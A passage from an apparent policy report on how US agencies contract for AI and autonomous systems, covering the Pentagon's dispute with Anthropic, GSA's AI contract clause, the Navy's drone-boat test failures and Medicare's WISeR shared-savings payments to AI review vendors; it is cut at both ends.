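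The department's choice is odd given its objection to Anthropic's supposed veto, because a company that runs safeguards in its own cloud can more easily interrupt a mission than one that cannot reach its installed model. The published terms do not settle what happens if a safeguard blocks a lawful use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that he hoped the government would keep working with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". That suggests the safeguards may last only as long as OpenAI's models are good enough to make up for the annoyance.

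### Whether other vendors stopped negotiating

Tillipman warned in Washington Technology that if hard bargaining can get a company declared a supply-chain risk, other companies will accept what the government demands. She thinks this would hurt the government too, because vendors afraid to negotiate will not tell it when its proposals are inadequate.

The agreements that followed seem to support her. On May 1, the department announced deals to put more companies' technology on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI) and a startup called Reflection. Senator Elizabeth Warren's July letter to Hegseth adds Oracle. According to Warren (2026), department officials hoped the deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections.

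But neither xAI nor OpenAI could have been reacting to the designation, because it had not happened yet. Axios had reported xAI's agreement for classified systems on February 23, four days before Hegseth carried out his threat. OpenAI negotiated its agreement over a few days and signed it on the day of the deadline, though the company may well have known about the threat.

Competition probably mattered as well. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Altman told his staff that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would in effect offer to do whatever the department wanted. A vendor facing such competitors has a reason to accept "any lawful use" even if the worst penalty for refusing is losing the sale.

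Some negotiation continued after the designation was announced. Three days later, OpenAI won its new surveillance clause and the department's assurance that military intelligence agencies would not use its services without a new agreement. OpenAI says it had also refused the phrase about minimal refusal rates. It told the government that Anthropic should not be designated and asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company.

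Pressure from outside government helped Anthropic. Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed a letter supporting its position, and a user boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store. This is the reputation effect from the worked model, and here it favoured a vendor that had refused a government customer.

Other vendors may draw different lessons from the case depending on which court they believe. If Lin is right that the government punished Anthropic for its public criticism, a vendor can still ask for safety terms as long as it does so quietly. If the appeals court is right that the refusal itself justified the designation, even a polite private refusal could be dangerous. Lawyers seem to be preparing for both possibilities. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* predicts more caution about publicising disputes. In Law360's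 *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys at Blank Rome suggest that companies consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products.

That advice goes further than the government's position in court. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that Justice Department lawyers said the measures in the San Francisco case did not stop military suppliers from using Claude for other work. Suppliers may drop Claude anyway, because keeping one AI tool is rarely worth risking a large defence contract.

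The evidence so far supports a narrower version of Tillipman's argument. Vendors have become less likely to demand an outright ban on a lawful use, but at least one still bargained over technical safeguards and the wording of limits. A proper test would compare the terms companies obtained before and after February 27. Warren asked for the full text of the May agreements and asked whether the department had given any company a concession it had refused Anthropic. The answers would show whether companies such as Google or Microsoft had won protections privately.

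Vendors may find it harder to negotiate over technical safeguards. Tillipman reads Hegseth's instruction to prefer models without "usage policy constraints" as covering built-in refusals as well as contract terms. If officials apply it that way, a vendor that spends more on safeguards could have a harder time selling its product to the department, even though a buyer should want to encourage that spending.

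The department could have taken the less drastic course of letting the agreement end, accepting Amodei's offer of help with the transition and buying from another vendor. The Yale Journal on Regulation notes that it instead used a rarely invoked law rather than winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement. Because the parties to an OT write their own exit terms, future agreements could include a fixed handover period, a price for continued service during it, and a promise that neither side will seek further penalties over a disagreement about permitted uses. The vendor could then object to a use it considered unsafe and lose only that contract, and the military would have time to replace the model.

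## The General Services Administration's clause for language models

The General Services Administration (GSA) has written a single clause for the language models it buys, whereas the Pentagon negotiated its AI terms with each company separately. Clause 552.239-7001 took effect on October 19, 2026, and could apply to the many agencies that order through GSA's contracts. Vendors must report changes that weaken a model's safeguards, and the government may test a model or suspend its use. A vendor that loses a contract for cause may also have to pay for removing its system, up to a quarter of the order's value.

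### From the first draft to the final clause

The clause grew partly out of Executive Order 14319, the July 2025 order on "woke AI". The order requires agencies to buy only AI models that follow "unbiased AI principles" (Will, *'Hallelujah'*, 2026). GSA's March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, turned those principles into contract duties, requiring models to answer factual questions truthfully, admit uncertainty and avoid favouring "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion".

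If an agency terminated a contract for cause because the vendor had failed to follow these principles, the vendor owed "reasonable decommissioning costs", with no cap. Violating any other part of the draft did not carry this penalty, so a vendor whose model leaked personal data could lose the contract but would not owe these costs.

The draft also drew on guidance from the Office of Management and Budget. Its ban on foreign AI relied on the office's Memorandum M-25-22, and it required vendors to supply information for the impact assessments that Memorandum M-25-21 requires. On request, vendors had to make "commercial efforts" to implement any AI directive the office issued during the contract. A vendor could not know when it signed how much those directives would cost to implement, so it would probably have raised its price to cover the risk.

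The March draft also contained a civilian version of the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use". Vendors would have had to license their systems for any lawful government purpose, and a system could not have refused a request because of the vendor's own policies. The draft did not require vendors to retrain their models. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) explains that the term would have affected filters and other safeguards that work while someone is using the model. The draft also required vendors to report weaker safeguards, so a vendor might have had to switch off a filter and then tell the government it had done so.

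GSA published a revised draft on June 17. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the agency pulled back the broad licence, capped the decommissioning costs and promised vendors written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination. But GSA also made the duty to follow the unbiased AI principles stricter by removing the words "commercial efforts", according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). A vendor could then have been in breach whenever its model fell short, however hard it had tried.

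GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. It announced the final version on September 28 as a class deviation, which stays in force until the agency withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. The last column of the table relies on Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) and the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

| | March draft | June revision | Final clause |
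|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Any AI the vendor supplies or uses for the contract | Language models that process government data, except those inside common products | Language models the government buys that process its data, including those in document and productivity tools |
| **Accuracy and neutrality** | "Commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles | Vendor must follow the principles | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
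| **Suspension** | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | "At any time" |
| **Decommissioning costs after termination for cause** | All reasonable costs, if the vendor broke the principles | Capped, after notice and a chance to fix the problem | Capped at 25% of the affected order |
| **Other companies** | Vendor answers for every company that provides the AI | Separate duties for developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Duties pass only to subcontractors that handle government data |

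Jones Walker, another law firm, notes that the June revision excluded language models inside products such as word processors. But the final clause covers such products if the language model is a material feature. Many agencies get their AI as an addition to office software, so the June wording could have missed much of the AI the government uses.

### What the safety terms cost a vendor

A vendor must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. Sending the notice costs little, but someone at the company has to recognise the violation and be willing to report it. The report may also give the government the evidence it needs to terminate the contract for cause. The clause appears to have no separate penalty for failing to report, so a vendor that thinks the agency is unlikely to find out may be better off saying nothing, unless the false-claims laws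 covered in a later section apply.

The vendor has seven days to report a material change that makes the model more biased, weakens its safeguards or makes its answers worse. Law Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that the seven days start when the vendor identifies the change, so the agency may already have been using the worse model for some time. The notice must explain the change, its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and any negative effects the vendor found.

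Large developers already compare new versions of their models with old ones, so their main extra cost is deciding which changes are material. A vendor that does less testing will have less to report, so the agency should specify the tests in the contract, as with monitoring in the worked model.

Neither notice would have helped much in Michigan, where the software was badly wrong from the start. A wrong decision about a person also isn't necessarily a violation of the clause, so an agency that wants to be told about such decisions has to ask for that separately.

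Before it replaces a model, the vendor must use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new one alongside the old, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. This should be cheap for a vendor that already gives its commercial customers plenty of warning. On September 30, for example, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire one of its Claude models, and recommended a replacement. A vendor that resells another company's model has less control. If that company retires the model, the reseller only has to pass on the news within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the replacement once it is available.

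The clause requires a vendor to use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model that gives accurate and objective answers to factual questions. A vendor that already tests for factual errors probably has to spend little more to comply. A breach is hard to prove, because a high error rate alone does not show that the vendor's efforts were unreasonable. The clause sets no test or maximum error rate, but an agency could set one in its own order.

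It is unclear whether "reasonable efforts" also applies to the part of the sentence that says the vendor "must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". If it does not, a single overconfident answer could be a breach. A court would probably avoid that reading, since no vendor can promise that its model will never give such an answer.

The government may run its own automated tests on the system its staff use, and the vendor must make its best efforts to provide the tools. The March draft had required the tools outright. Testing the live system is valuable because a vendor could tune a demonstration copy to do well on the tests. The tools mostly require engineering time from the vendor, which could also use them for its other customers.

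For systems that act on their own, the vendor must also provide a summary of the steps the system took, the sources it used and when human reviewers had access. The summary covers only the steps the system records, so a vendor that records less has less to provide. If a required feature does not exist when the contract starts, the vendor may offer a temporary substitute while it makes its best efforts to build the feature. These rights will achieve little if agencies lack the staff to use them, as with NASA's unused right to see Boeing's simulation data.

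Suspension may give a vendor a stronger reason to spend on safety than the decommissioning penalty does. If an agency spends $2 million a year on a model priced by usage, suspending the model immediately starts costing the vendor about $167,000 a month. The agency does not have to prove a breach first, as it would to terminate for cause.

However, the earlier drafts allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed performance problems, and the final clause drops that condition. If officials can suspend a model for reasons unrelated to how well it works, better testing protects the vendor less. The government's treatment of Anthropic gives vendors some reason to worry about this.

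The clause also overrides any conflicting vendor policy or terms of service, including terms that users accept by clicking a button. A vendor therefore cannot use its standard licence to cancel the government's right to test. To comply, it must do some legal work and give up some control over its product. Because the clause overrides only conflicting terms, a licence's limit on damages for wrong answers may well survive if the clause does not address those damages.

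The vendor must include the clause in its contracts with subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying, operating or monitoring the model. It must use its best efforts to vet them, collect their attestations and keep records of its checks. The vendor remains responsible to the government for a subcontractor's failures, so a reseller may have to pay for a fault in a model that it cannot retrain. It can protect itself only if the developer agrees to reimburse it, and a small reseller has little power to insist on that.

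### How the penalty works

Suppose an agency places a $2 million order for a language model that helps its staff screen benefit applications. An update makes the model recommend rejecting many people who qualify. The vendor does not fix the problem after a formal warning, and the agency terminates the order for cause. Exporting the agency's data and disconnecting the model from its case files costs $800,000.

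The cap is 25% of the order, so the vendor pays $500,000 and the agency pays the other $300,000. If the removal had cost $300,000, the vendor would have paid all of it. If the agency had bought the same system for $1, the vendor would have paid 25 cents.

The cap depends on the price, but the cost of removal depends on how deeply the agency has built the model into its work, so even a cheap system can be very expensive to remove. The two sides could also disagree about what decommissioning includes, since the March draft did not define it. For example, an agency might reasonably want to count the cost of training its staff on a replacement.

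The payment covers none of the applicants' losses. In the worked model, a vendor with $10 million or less at stake spent nothing on safety, so a $500,000 penalty would have little effect by itself. But the penalties could add up for a widely used model. If 40 agencies with $2 million orders all terminated for cause over the same fault, the vendor could owe up to $20 million. Each agency would have to prove its own case, and some would probably rather keep a faulty model than lose it.

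The March draft, by contrast, had no cap, so a vendor that had sold its system for $1 could have owed the full $800,000 if it broke the unbiased AI principles. Few vendors would offer a $1 price on those terms, and small companies might not have bid at all. A cap based on the cost of removal, or a fixed minimum amount, would have given vendors that sell at low prices some reason to comply.

The cap seems to limit only decommissioning costs, so the agency would keep its other remedies under the standard commercial clause, including free repairs and damages. That clause would still exclude most consequential damages. The vendor would also have to disclose the termination in later federal bids.

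The heaviest remedy is debarment, which excludes a company from government contracts. In *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, GSA's senior procurement executive, Koses (2026), tells staff to refer serious performance deficiencies to the official who decides on debarment. Deficiencies that last a long time or affect several contracts may justify debarment. A vendor that sold its system for $1 would worry much more about debarment than about 25 cents.

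### Did the near-free deals fall under the clause?

The $1 order is close to real prices. In 2025, GSA began making government-wide AI deals under a programme called OneGov, which let agencies get Claude for $1 per user and Gemini for $0.47 per agency (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). At a quarter of the price, the cap would be about 12 cents for an agency's Gemini order and $2,500 for a Claude order covering 10,000 users.

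Suspension would not have worked well against these vendors either. A company that charges $1 per user almost certainly loses money when people use its product heavily, so a suspension would have saved it money in the short run. The company would still have lost the chance to win future paying customers, which was presumably why it set the price so low.

But given the timing, the penalty probably applied to few, if any, of these orders. Under the rules Koses describes, a new GSA clause applies to solicitations issued on or after its effective date. Officials may add it to an existing contract only if they give the vendor "appropriate consideration", meaning something of value in return. Claude's $1 offer was due to end in October, within two weeks of the clause taking effect, and Gemini's was due to expire on November 15. There is no public sign that GSA amended either deal before it was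 due to end.

The cap matters more under the deals that replaced them. OpenAI switched to usage-based pricing in September 2026. On October 27, GSA announced a similar agreement for Claude, with a 40% discount and no minimum purchase. An agency that uses these models heavily could easily place a $2 million order. But a discount reduces the penalty along with the price. At 40% off, a $2 million order drops to $1.2 million, and the cap falls from $500,000 to $300,000.

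Usage-based pricing also makes it harder to say what the order is worth. Suppose an agency sets aside $2 million but has used only $200,000 when it terminates. The cap could be $500,000 or $50,000, depending on which figure is used. The analyst firm Gartner has warned that customers find usage-based AI costs hard to predict, so estimates may be far off. An agency can avoid a dispute by stating in the order which figure the cap is based on.

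It is unclear whether the new Claude agreement includes the clause. GSA announced the agreement eight days after the clause took effect, but the clause would not apply automatically if the agreement counts as a change to an existing contract.

### What industry wanted and what GSA changed

According to Alston & Bird, GSA said at a listening session in July that it wanted the clause to protect the public's data while letting agencies adopt AI quickly. This focus on data explains why so much of the clause deals with who owns government data and who may train models on it, and why it does little for someone whose application a model wrongly rejects.

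Companies objected to the cost of the March draft. The Coalition for Government Procurement's *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) warned that its burdens could drive companies out of the federal market, and proposed tiers of duties for different uses of AI. GSA narrowed the clause considerably. It no longer applies to AI that a vendor uses only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. But it still appears to impose the same basic duties for a chatbot that drafts emails as for a system that screens benefit applications.

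Tiers would have improved safety and cost less. A vendor would have spent less on paperwork for harmless uses, and GSA could have asked for much more testing where a mistake might leave someone without their income. But tiers are difficult to apply because agencies often use general-purpose tools in ways nobody planned when they bought them. An email assistant, for example, could be summarising benefit claims within weeks.

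The other main complaint was that the terms were too vague. *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) asked for clearer unbiased AI principles and a defined period to fix problems before termination. BSA, a trade association for software companies, wanted the clause to require only commercially reasonable efforts from vendors. GSA largely agreed. It dropped the ban on building in "partisan or ideological judgments" and replaced most of the language on unbiased AI with the duty to make reasonable efforts. Jessica Tillipman welcomed the change, saying the original requirement had been unworkable technically and contractually.

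Some of the vague language remains. The clause no longer lists the unbiased AI principles, but vendors must still provide documents and testing methods related to them if an agency asks. The government may also test a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but does not know what that phrase means.

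This uncertainty could affect how a vendor spends its safety budget. If its managers fear that officials will object to an answer on politics, they may assign engineers to political questions rather than to errors about benefit rules. The Center for Democracy & Technology, which campaigns on similar issues, thinks the final wording leaves less room for political pressure than the drafts did, but still some.

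BSA also wanted the government to use widely available tests instead of undisclosed ones of its own. Vendors struggle to meet a standard they cannot see, but a vendor that knows the exact questions can train its model to answer them without otherwise improving it. GSA could publish what each test measures and the score it expects, while keeping the questions secret.

Open models caused a more practical problem, because anyone can download them and their developers may have no relationship with the vendor and no reason to sign anything. PSC (2026), a trade association for government service companies, called the duties for these developers unworkable. Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

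GSA mostly accepted Nvidia's argument by limiting the clause to subcontractors that handle government data. If a vendor runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the model's developer never sees that data. Vendors also no longer have to pass the rules on foreign control down to developers of fully open models, who publish their code and training data as well as their weights (the numbers a model learns in training). This exemption does not cover models for which only the weights are public.

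The distinction makes some sense for safety, because outsiders can inspect a fully open model much more thoroughly. But because the contract doesn't bind the developer, the vendor has to do the safety work itself. An agency should check that a vendor using an open model has the staff for this, since there may be nobody else to call when the model fails.

Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, saw many improvements in the final clause but thought parts of it could still keep technology companies out of the government market.

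### Use of the clause since October

GSA planned to add the clause to its schedule in an update on November 6. Contracting officers could already use it in other contracts. So far, no public report describes an agency suspending a model, running its own tests or charging decommissioning costs under the clause.

GSA has continued to make new deals. On October 23, Konkel (2026) reported in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* that the agency had reached an agreement with a Maryland firm that runs until September 2028. The public accounts do not show whether the contract includes the clause. If it does, that would be some evidence that a small vendor can handle the burdens that industry groups had warned about.

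Law Zava recommends that private companies ask for rights like those in the clause when they renew their AI contracts, especially the right to test a new model before the vendor retires the old one. If many companies did so, vendors could spread the cost of the testing tools across all their customers, and an agency with a small order would benefit from tools that no vendor would have built for it alone.

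## Fast buying of autonomous systems: the Navy's drone boats

GSA's clause gives agencies time to try a new AI model before they depend on it. In 2023, the Pentagon set out to buy thousands of drones and drone boats within two years, and it left much of the testing until after it had chosen the products. In Navy tests off California in 2025, more than a dozen boats stopped responding, another capsized a support boat, and two collided. The two companies that built the boats have kept their orders, and the military has since used boats from both against Iran.

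Software steers these boats, so this case is closer to an ordinary AI purchase than Starliner is. But their failures are just as obvious as Starliner's. People can notice one boat flying over another without an audit.

### How the fast routes work

An ordinary weapons programme starts with a detailed list of requirements. In a commercial solutions opening, the agency instead describes a problem and asks companies for short proposals based on technology they already have. It then negotiates prototype agreements, usually OTs, with the best candidates. These agreements can lead straight to production.

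The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, posted two such openings for drone software in July 2024, according to Army Technology. One was for software to coordinate hundreds or thousands of drones, and 132 companies sent in 165 proposals. By November, DIU had chosen Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero, Breaking Defense reported.

Fast buying also relies on small orders that can grow. In 2022, the Navy had a $2 million contract with the company now called BlackSea to start building five boats. By October 2025, that contract was worth up to $213 million, and BlackSea was building 32 boats a month, The Banner found.

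The drone boats also face lighter reviews. Federal law requires major weapons programmes to undergo operational testing, meaning trials under realistic conditions, before full production. A few hundred million dollars' worth of small boats would not normally count as a major programme, so the Navy has more freedom to decide how much testing is enough.

Much of the buying came under Replicator, a programme the Pentagon launched in August 2023. It aimed to field thousands of "attritable" systems, ones the military could accept losing, by August 2025. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the programme seemed to have fielded only hundreds by then. Officials told MeriTalk that they had thousands more on contract.

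### Three failures in three months

In May 2025, the Navy tried to launch 30 boats running Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. Boats rejected their instructions and idled, and personnel spent the night towing them to shore. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and checked the software's configuration. The sailors also accused Anduril of giving misleading guidance, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*

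On June 23, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of a harbour when the drone's engine came on. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. The Navy's preliminary finding was that the drone had received an "inadvertent command", according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The Navy did not say whether the command came from a person or a technical fault. It paused the exercise to review safety and added new procedures.

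In the July collision, one boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identifies the stalled boat as Saronic's and the moving one as BlackSea's. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the June and July accidents both involved software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software.

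### What happened to the vendors

| Vendor | Product | Known agreements | After the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackSea | 16-foot boats | Navy contract, $2 million in 2022 | Contract worth up to $213 million by October 2025 |
| Saronic | Corsair boats | DIU prototype OTs worth over $26 million; $392 million production OT | 300 boats built by May 2026, according to the company |
| L3Harris | Software for controlling swarms | DIU prototype award, 2024 | DIU paused a contract worth nearly $20 million |
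| Anduril | Lattice software | DIU prototype award, 2024 | Pentagon ordered up to $50 million more of its Altius aerial drones in November 2025 |

Only L3Harris is known to have lost work. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that DIU had paused L3Harris's contract indefinitely after the collision. DIU would not comment, and L3Harris said it stood behind its product. The pause does not prove that L3Harris's software caused the collision, and it is unclear whether the work has resumed.

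Saronic received an order worth nearly $197 million in the same month as the collision, though the order may have come first. The Navy had signed the production agreement covering that order on May 16, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy moves to buy autonomous maritime drones from Saronic via $392M OTA*. It had therefore committed to producing Saronic's boats about two months before one stalled in front of a BlackSea boat.

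The setbacks led the Pentagon to put the Navy unit that bought the boats under review, and the deputy defense secretary questioned whether some of the unit's purchases were cost-effective.

No public record shows who paid to repair the boats or repeat the tests. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to discuss the accidents with Reuters. Under the usual contract terms, the Navy would probably have paid for damage to a BlackSea boat it had already accepted, but an OT could set different terms. The Navy presumably paid for its own people's time, including the night they spent towing.

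A strict liability term might not have helped much. When one company builds the boat, another writes the software and a sailor gives the commands, each can blame the others. The Navy could avoid this by making one vendor responsible for both the boat and the software, as Indiana did with IBM for its welfare system. That vendor would charge for the risk, and the Navy would find it harder to switch to better software later.

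### The case for speed

Delay also has drawbacks. The Navy began using Corsairs in the Middle East in late March 2026. In June, one rescued the crew of an Army helicopter that Iran had shot down, according to *Kamikaze Drone Boats Used By U.S. In Combat For The First Time* (Altman, 2026). In July, three more struck a naval base at Bandar Abbas. A conventional programme that started in 2023 might well have had no boat ready for either job.

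Buying in small batches also limits the cost of a mistake. When BlackSea's contract covered five boats, the Navy had only about $2 million at risk on the design. A failed test of an uncrewed boat is much less dangerous than a failed test of a crewed spacecraft, although it can still endanger people on a support boat.

Some faults appear only when several products and their operators work together. BlackSea could have tested its boat for months in Baltimore without learning how it would behave near a stalled Saronic boat while officials were trying to fix the software. Anduril similarly describes test failures of its own products as a natural and intentional part of development.

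Saronic also risks losing future orders. If it makes a 10% profit on a $197 million order, another like it would be worth about $20 million to the company. In the worked model, the prospect of losing that second order has the same effect as a $20 million liability cap, and the Navy can withhold the order without proving a breach. DIU paused L3Harris's contract within weeks, whereas Indiana waited almost eight years after ending IBM's contract for a court to set its damages.

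This incentive is strongest for young companies. L3Harris has annual sales of around $20 billion, so a $20 million pause hardly affects it. The same pause could have threatened Saronic's future, since its known prototype agreements came to about $34 million before its production deal.

### Unfinished tests and unchecked claims

The next order is an incentive only if the vendor believes it could lose that order. There is no public sign that the Navy reduced its orders from BlackSea or Saronic after the accidents. The Navy may have been satisfied with the fixes, or thought it needed the boats too much to stop buying them.

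The second explanation has become more plausible since the war with Iran began, because the Navy will find it hard to stop buying from a company whose boats it is already using in a war. In March 2026, a Pentagon spokesperson said that BlackSea's boats had spent over 450 hours on patrol in the conflict. *Exclusive-US deploys uncrewed drone boats in conflict with Iran* (Jeans, 2026) also reported that one of the boats had become inoperable during another failed test in the preceding weeks.

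The small-batch argument also weakens as production grows. In June 2025, the U.S. Navy was still assigning its small drone boats to squadrons for "testing and experimentation", but BlackSea was building dozens a month by that summer. At 32 a month, a design fault that takes six months to find will be in 192 boats. Software is quicker to correct than a hull, but each new version still needs testing.

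According to Responsible Statecraft, the Wall Street Journal found that some Replicator systems were "unfinished or existed only as a concept" when the Pentagon selected them. Officials therefore had very little to test. A two-year deadline gives them a reason to accept such systems anyway, because rejecting a weak product leaves them further from their target.

Vendors' own figures are a poor substitute for test results. *Saronic to develop autonomous logistics vessel for US Marine Corps* (Bahtic, 2026) repeats Saronic's claim that it has tested its autonomy technology over more than 350,000 nautical miles. Anduril says its Altius aerial drone has flown more than 2,000 hours, but neither figure shows how often something went wrong.

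The strike on Bandar Abbas showed that Corsairs could reach and hit a target. It provided less evidence about whether they can avoid friendly boats or stop when a sailor tells them to, the abilities that mattered off California.

### Fewer checks on fast purchases

The Pentagon has weakened some of its own checks. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing to cut its staff by roughly half. The cuts leave fewer independent experts to challenge a vendor's account of the next problem, though they can hardly explain the failed launch that same month, and the office may have had no part in the boat tests. Off California, the sharpest known warning came from four sailors who had to deal with the boats.

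Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 treats testing and certification rules as possible obstacles to rapid fielding and provides for a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Waivers can be sensible, since a rule meant to protect a ship's crew may serve little purpose on an uncrewed boat.

But a waiver also changes the vendor's incentives. Suppose two companies offer similar boats at a fixed price, and each expects to spend $3 million on a required test. If only one gets a waiver, it keeps the $3 million that the other spends on the test. Companies that expect waivers will put off expensive tests. The board could reduce this effect by granting a waiver only if the vendor cuts its price or agrees to pay for failures that the test would probably have caught.

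Congress has also considered loosening the rules. The defense policy bill proposed in 2025 would have rolled back requirements for testing and for disclosing cost data, according to Gledhill's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*. Supporters said the changes would improve efficiency and encourage innovation. Without the cost data, the Navy may not be able to tell whether a vendor's quote includes any serious testing.

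### Evidence from Ukraine and Britain

Ukraine is the best example of what fast buying can achieve. Its deputy prime minister said that 96% of the one million drones sent to the front in 2024 were made in Ukraine. Soldiers there use drones constantly and can quickly tell the manufacturers what fails.

Anduril's experience in Ukraine supports both sides of the argument. The company sent about 40 of its Ghost surveillance drones early in the war, but they struggled against Russian jamming. In December 2023 it delivered an improved model, which it says solved the earlier problems. Early trials are supposed to work roughly this way, but the improved model later had faults in other conditions. One spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during a US Army exercise in Germany in early 2025 because of a rotor problem that Anduril says it has fixed.

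Accounts of the Altius drone's performance in Ukraine differ. Soldiers from Ukraine's security service found that it crashed and missed targets, and Ukrainian forces stopped using it in 2024, according to TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*. Britain still announced a £30 million purchase of Altius drones for Ukraine in March 2025. The British defence ministry later said the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with them, according to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*.

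Both accounts could be true. The security service and the navy may have used different versions for different jobs, and Anduril may have fixed some of the faults in between. The purchase still shows a weakness in relying on future orders to motivate a vendor to invest in safety. A British-led fund paid for the drones and Ukrainians used them, so the incentive depended on Ukrainian complaints reaching British officials and changing their minds. A benefits agency is in a similar position, because it buys software whose errors affect applicants.

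In November 2025, the Pentagon announced a $50 million order for Altius drones on the same day that an Altius nosedived 8,000 feet during an Air Force test. Officials had presumably been preparing the order for weeks, so the timing shows little about how they reacted to the crash, but they evidently did not think they needed to wait for the test result.

### Testing before the larger order

The Navy waited for results from a first phase of testing at sea before ordering its next class of drone ship. In September 2026, it chose three companies to build 30 medium-sized vessels at about $40 million each, according to *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* (Ceder, 2026). *Saronic Wins Navy Production Contract for 180-Foot Autonomous Surface Vessel* (Schuler, 2026) reports that Saronic's 180-foot Marauder had to complete more than 140 scenarios before the company won its share of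 the order.

That sequence keeps much of the benefit of speed. The companies knew that a production order depended on performance at sea, so they had a reason to find faults beforehand. With three suppliers, the Navy can also move later orders away from a company whose ships keep failing, if the others can build more.

But losing one of these ships would cost about twice as much as the L3Harris contract that DIU paused, so the Navy can no longer treat a collision as an inexpensive way to learn. For purchases of this size, it has good reason to specify in the contract who pays for repairs and repeat tests.

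## Paying AI vendors a share of savings: Medicare's WISeR model

In the purchases described so far, vendors earned money by delivering a product or service, and the contract determined what they lost if that product or service failed. In January 2026, Medicare, the public health insurance programme for Americans over 65 and some younger disabled people, began paying six technology companies a share of what it saves when they turn down doctors' requests for certain treatments. The companies use AI to help review these requests. A vendor on these terms can profit from wrongly turning down a request, much as Michigan's unemployment agency collected money from false fraud findings.

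The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, calls the programme the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. It applies in six states and should run until the end of 2031. The treatments included in the first year include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, neck fusion surgery and, in some areas, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS chose treatments with a history of waste or fraud and left out emergency care and any treatment that would put patients at substantial risk if delayed.

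Medicare had rarely required doctors to request approval before treating a patient. Under WISeR, a doctor can either request it or treat the patient first and wait while the vendor reviews the claim.

### How the vendors earn their fee

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives the formula. For each denied request, the vendor earns

fee = B × (1 − D) × 25% × Q

B is the average amount that Medicare recently paid in that state when a patient had the treatment, excluding the patient's share. D is a discount for savings that Medicare would have made anyway, equal to the percentage of such claims that its regular claims processors refused as medically unnecessary in 2025. Q depends on the vendor's quality score, which reflects the accuracy and timeliness of its decisions. A score of 85 or more earns the full fee, a score from 60 to 84 earns 95% of it, and any lower score, even zero, earns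 90%.

If the doctor treated the patient first, the formula uses the actual payment that Medicare avoided instead of the average.

The vendor earns nothing for approving a request. For denials, it gets one fee per patient and treatment in any 120-day period, however often the doctor resubmits the request, and it pays for the review of each resubmission. It loses the fee if it approves a request resubmitted within the 120 days, or if an appeal succeeds. If CMS has already paid the fee, CMS takes the money back, usually by deducting it from later fees.

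CMS settles each quarter's fees at least 120 days after the quarter ends, but it may advance half of the expected amount without adjusting it for quality. In its 2025 request for applications, CMS had planned to hold fees for resubmitted requests for up to a year. It revised the guide's payment method on December 23, 2025, nine days before the launch, to match an amendment to the vendors' agreements. The version histories for February and May 2026 list no further change to the formula.

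CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* defends these terms. A licensed clinician must confirm every denial, and doctors can resubmit a denied request as often as they like and discuss each resubmission with a clinician. CMS also audits decisions against Medicare's coverage rules, which WISeR does not change. If a vendor performs badly, CMS can demand a corrective action plan, withhold fees or remove it from the programme.

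Removal is a much bigger threat for a vendor than losing 10% of the fee, and CMS would have replacements to consider. Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) obtained through a lawsuit include applications from 66 companies for the six places.

### What a wrongful denial is worth

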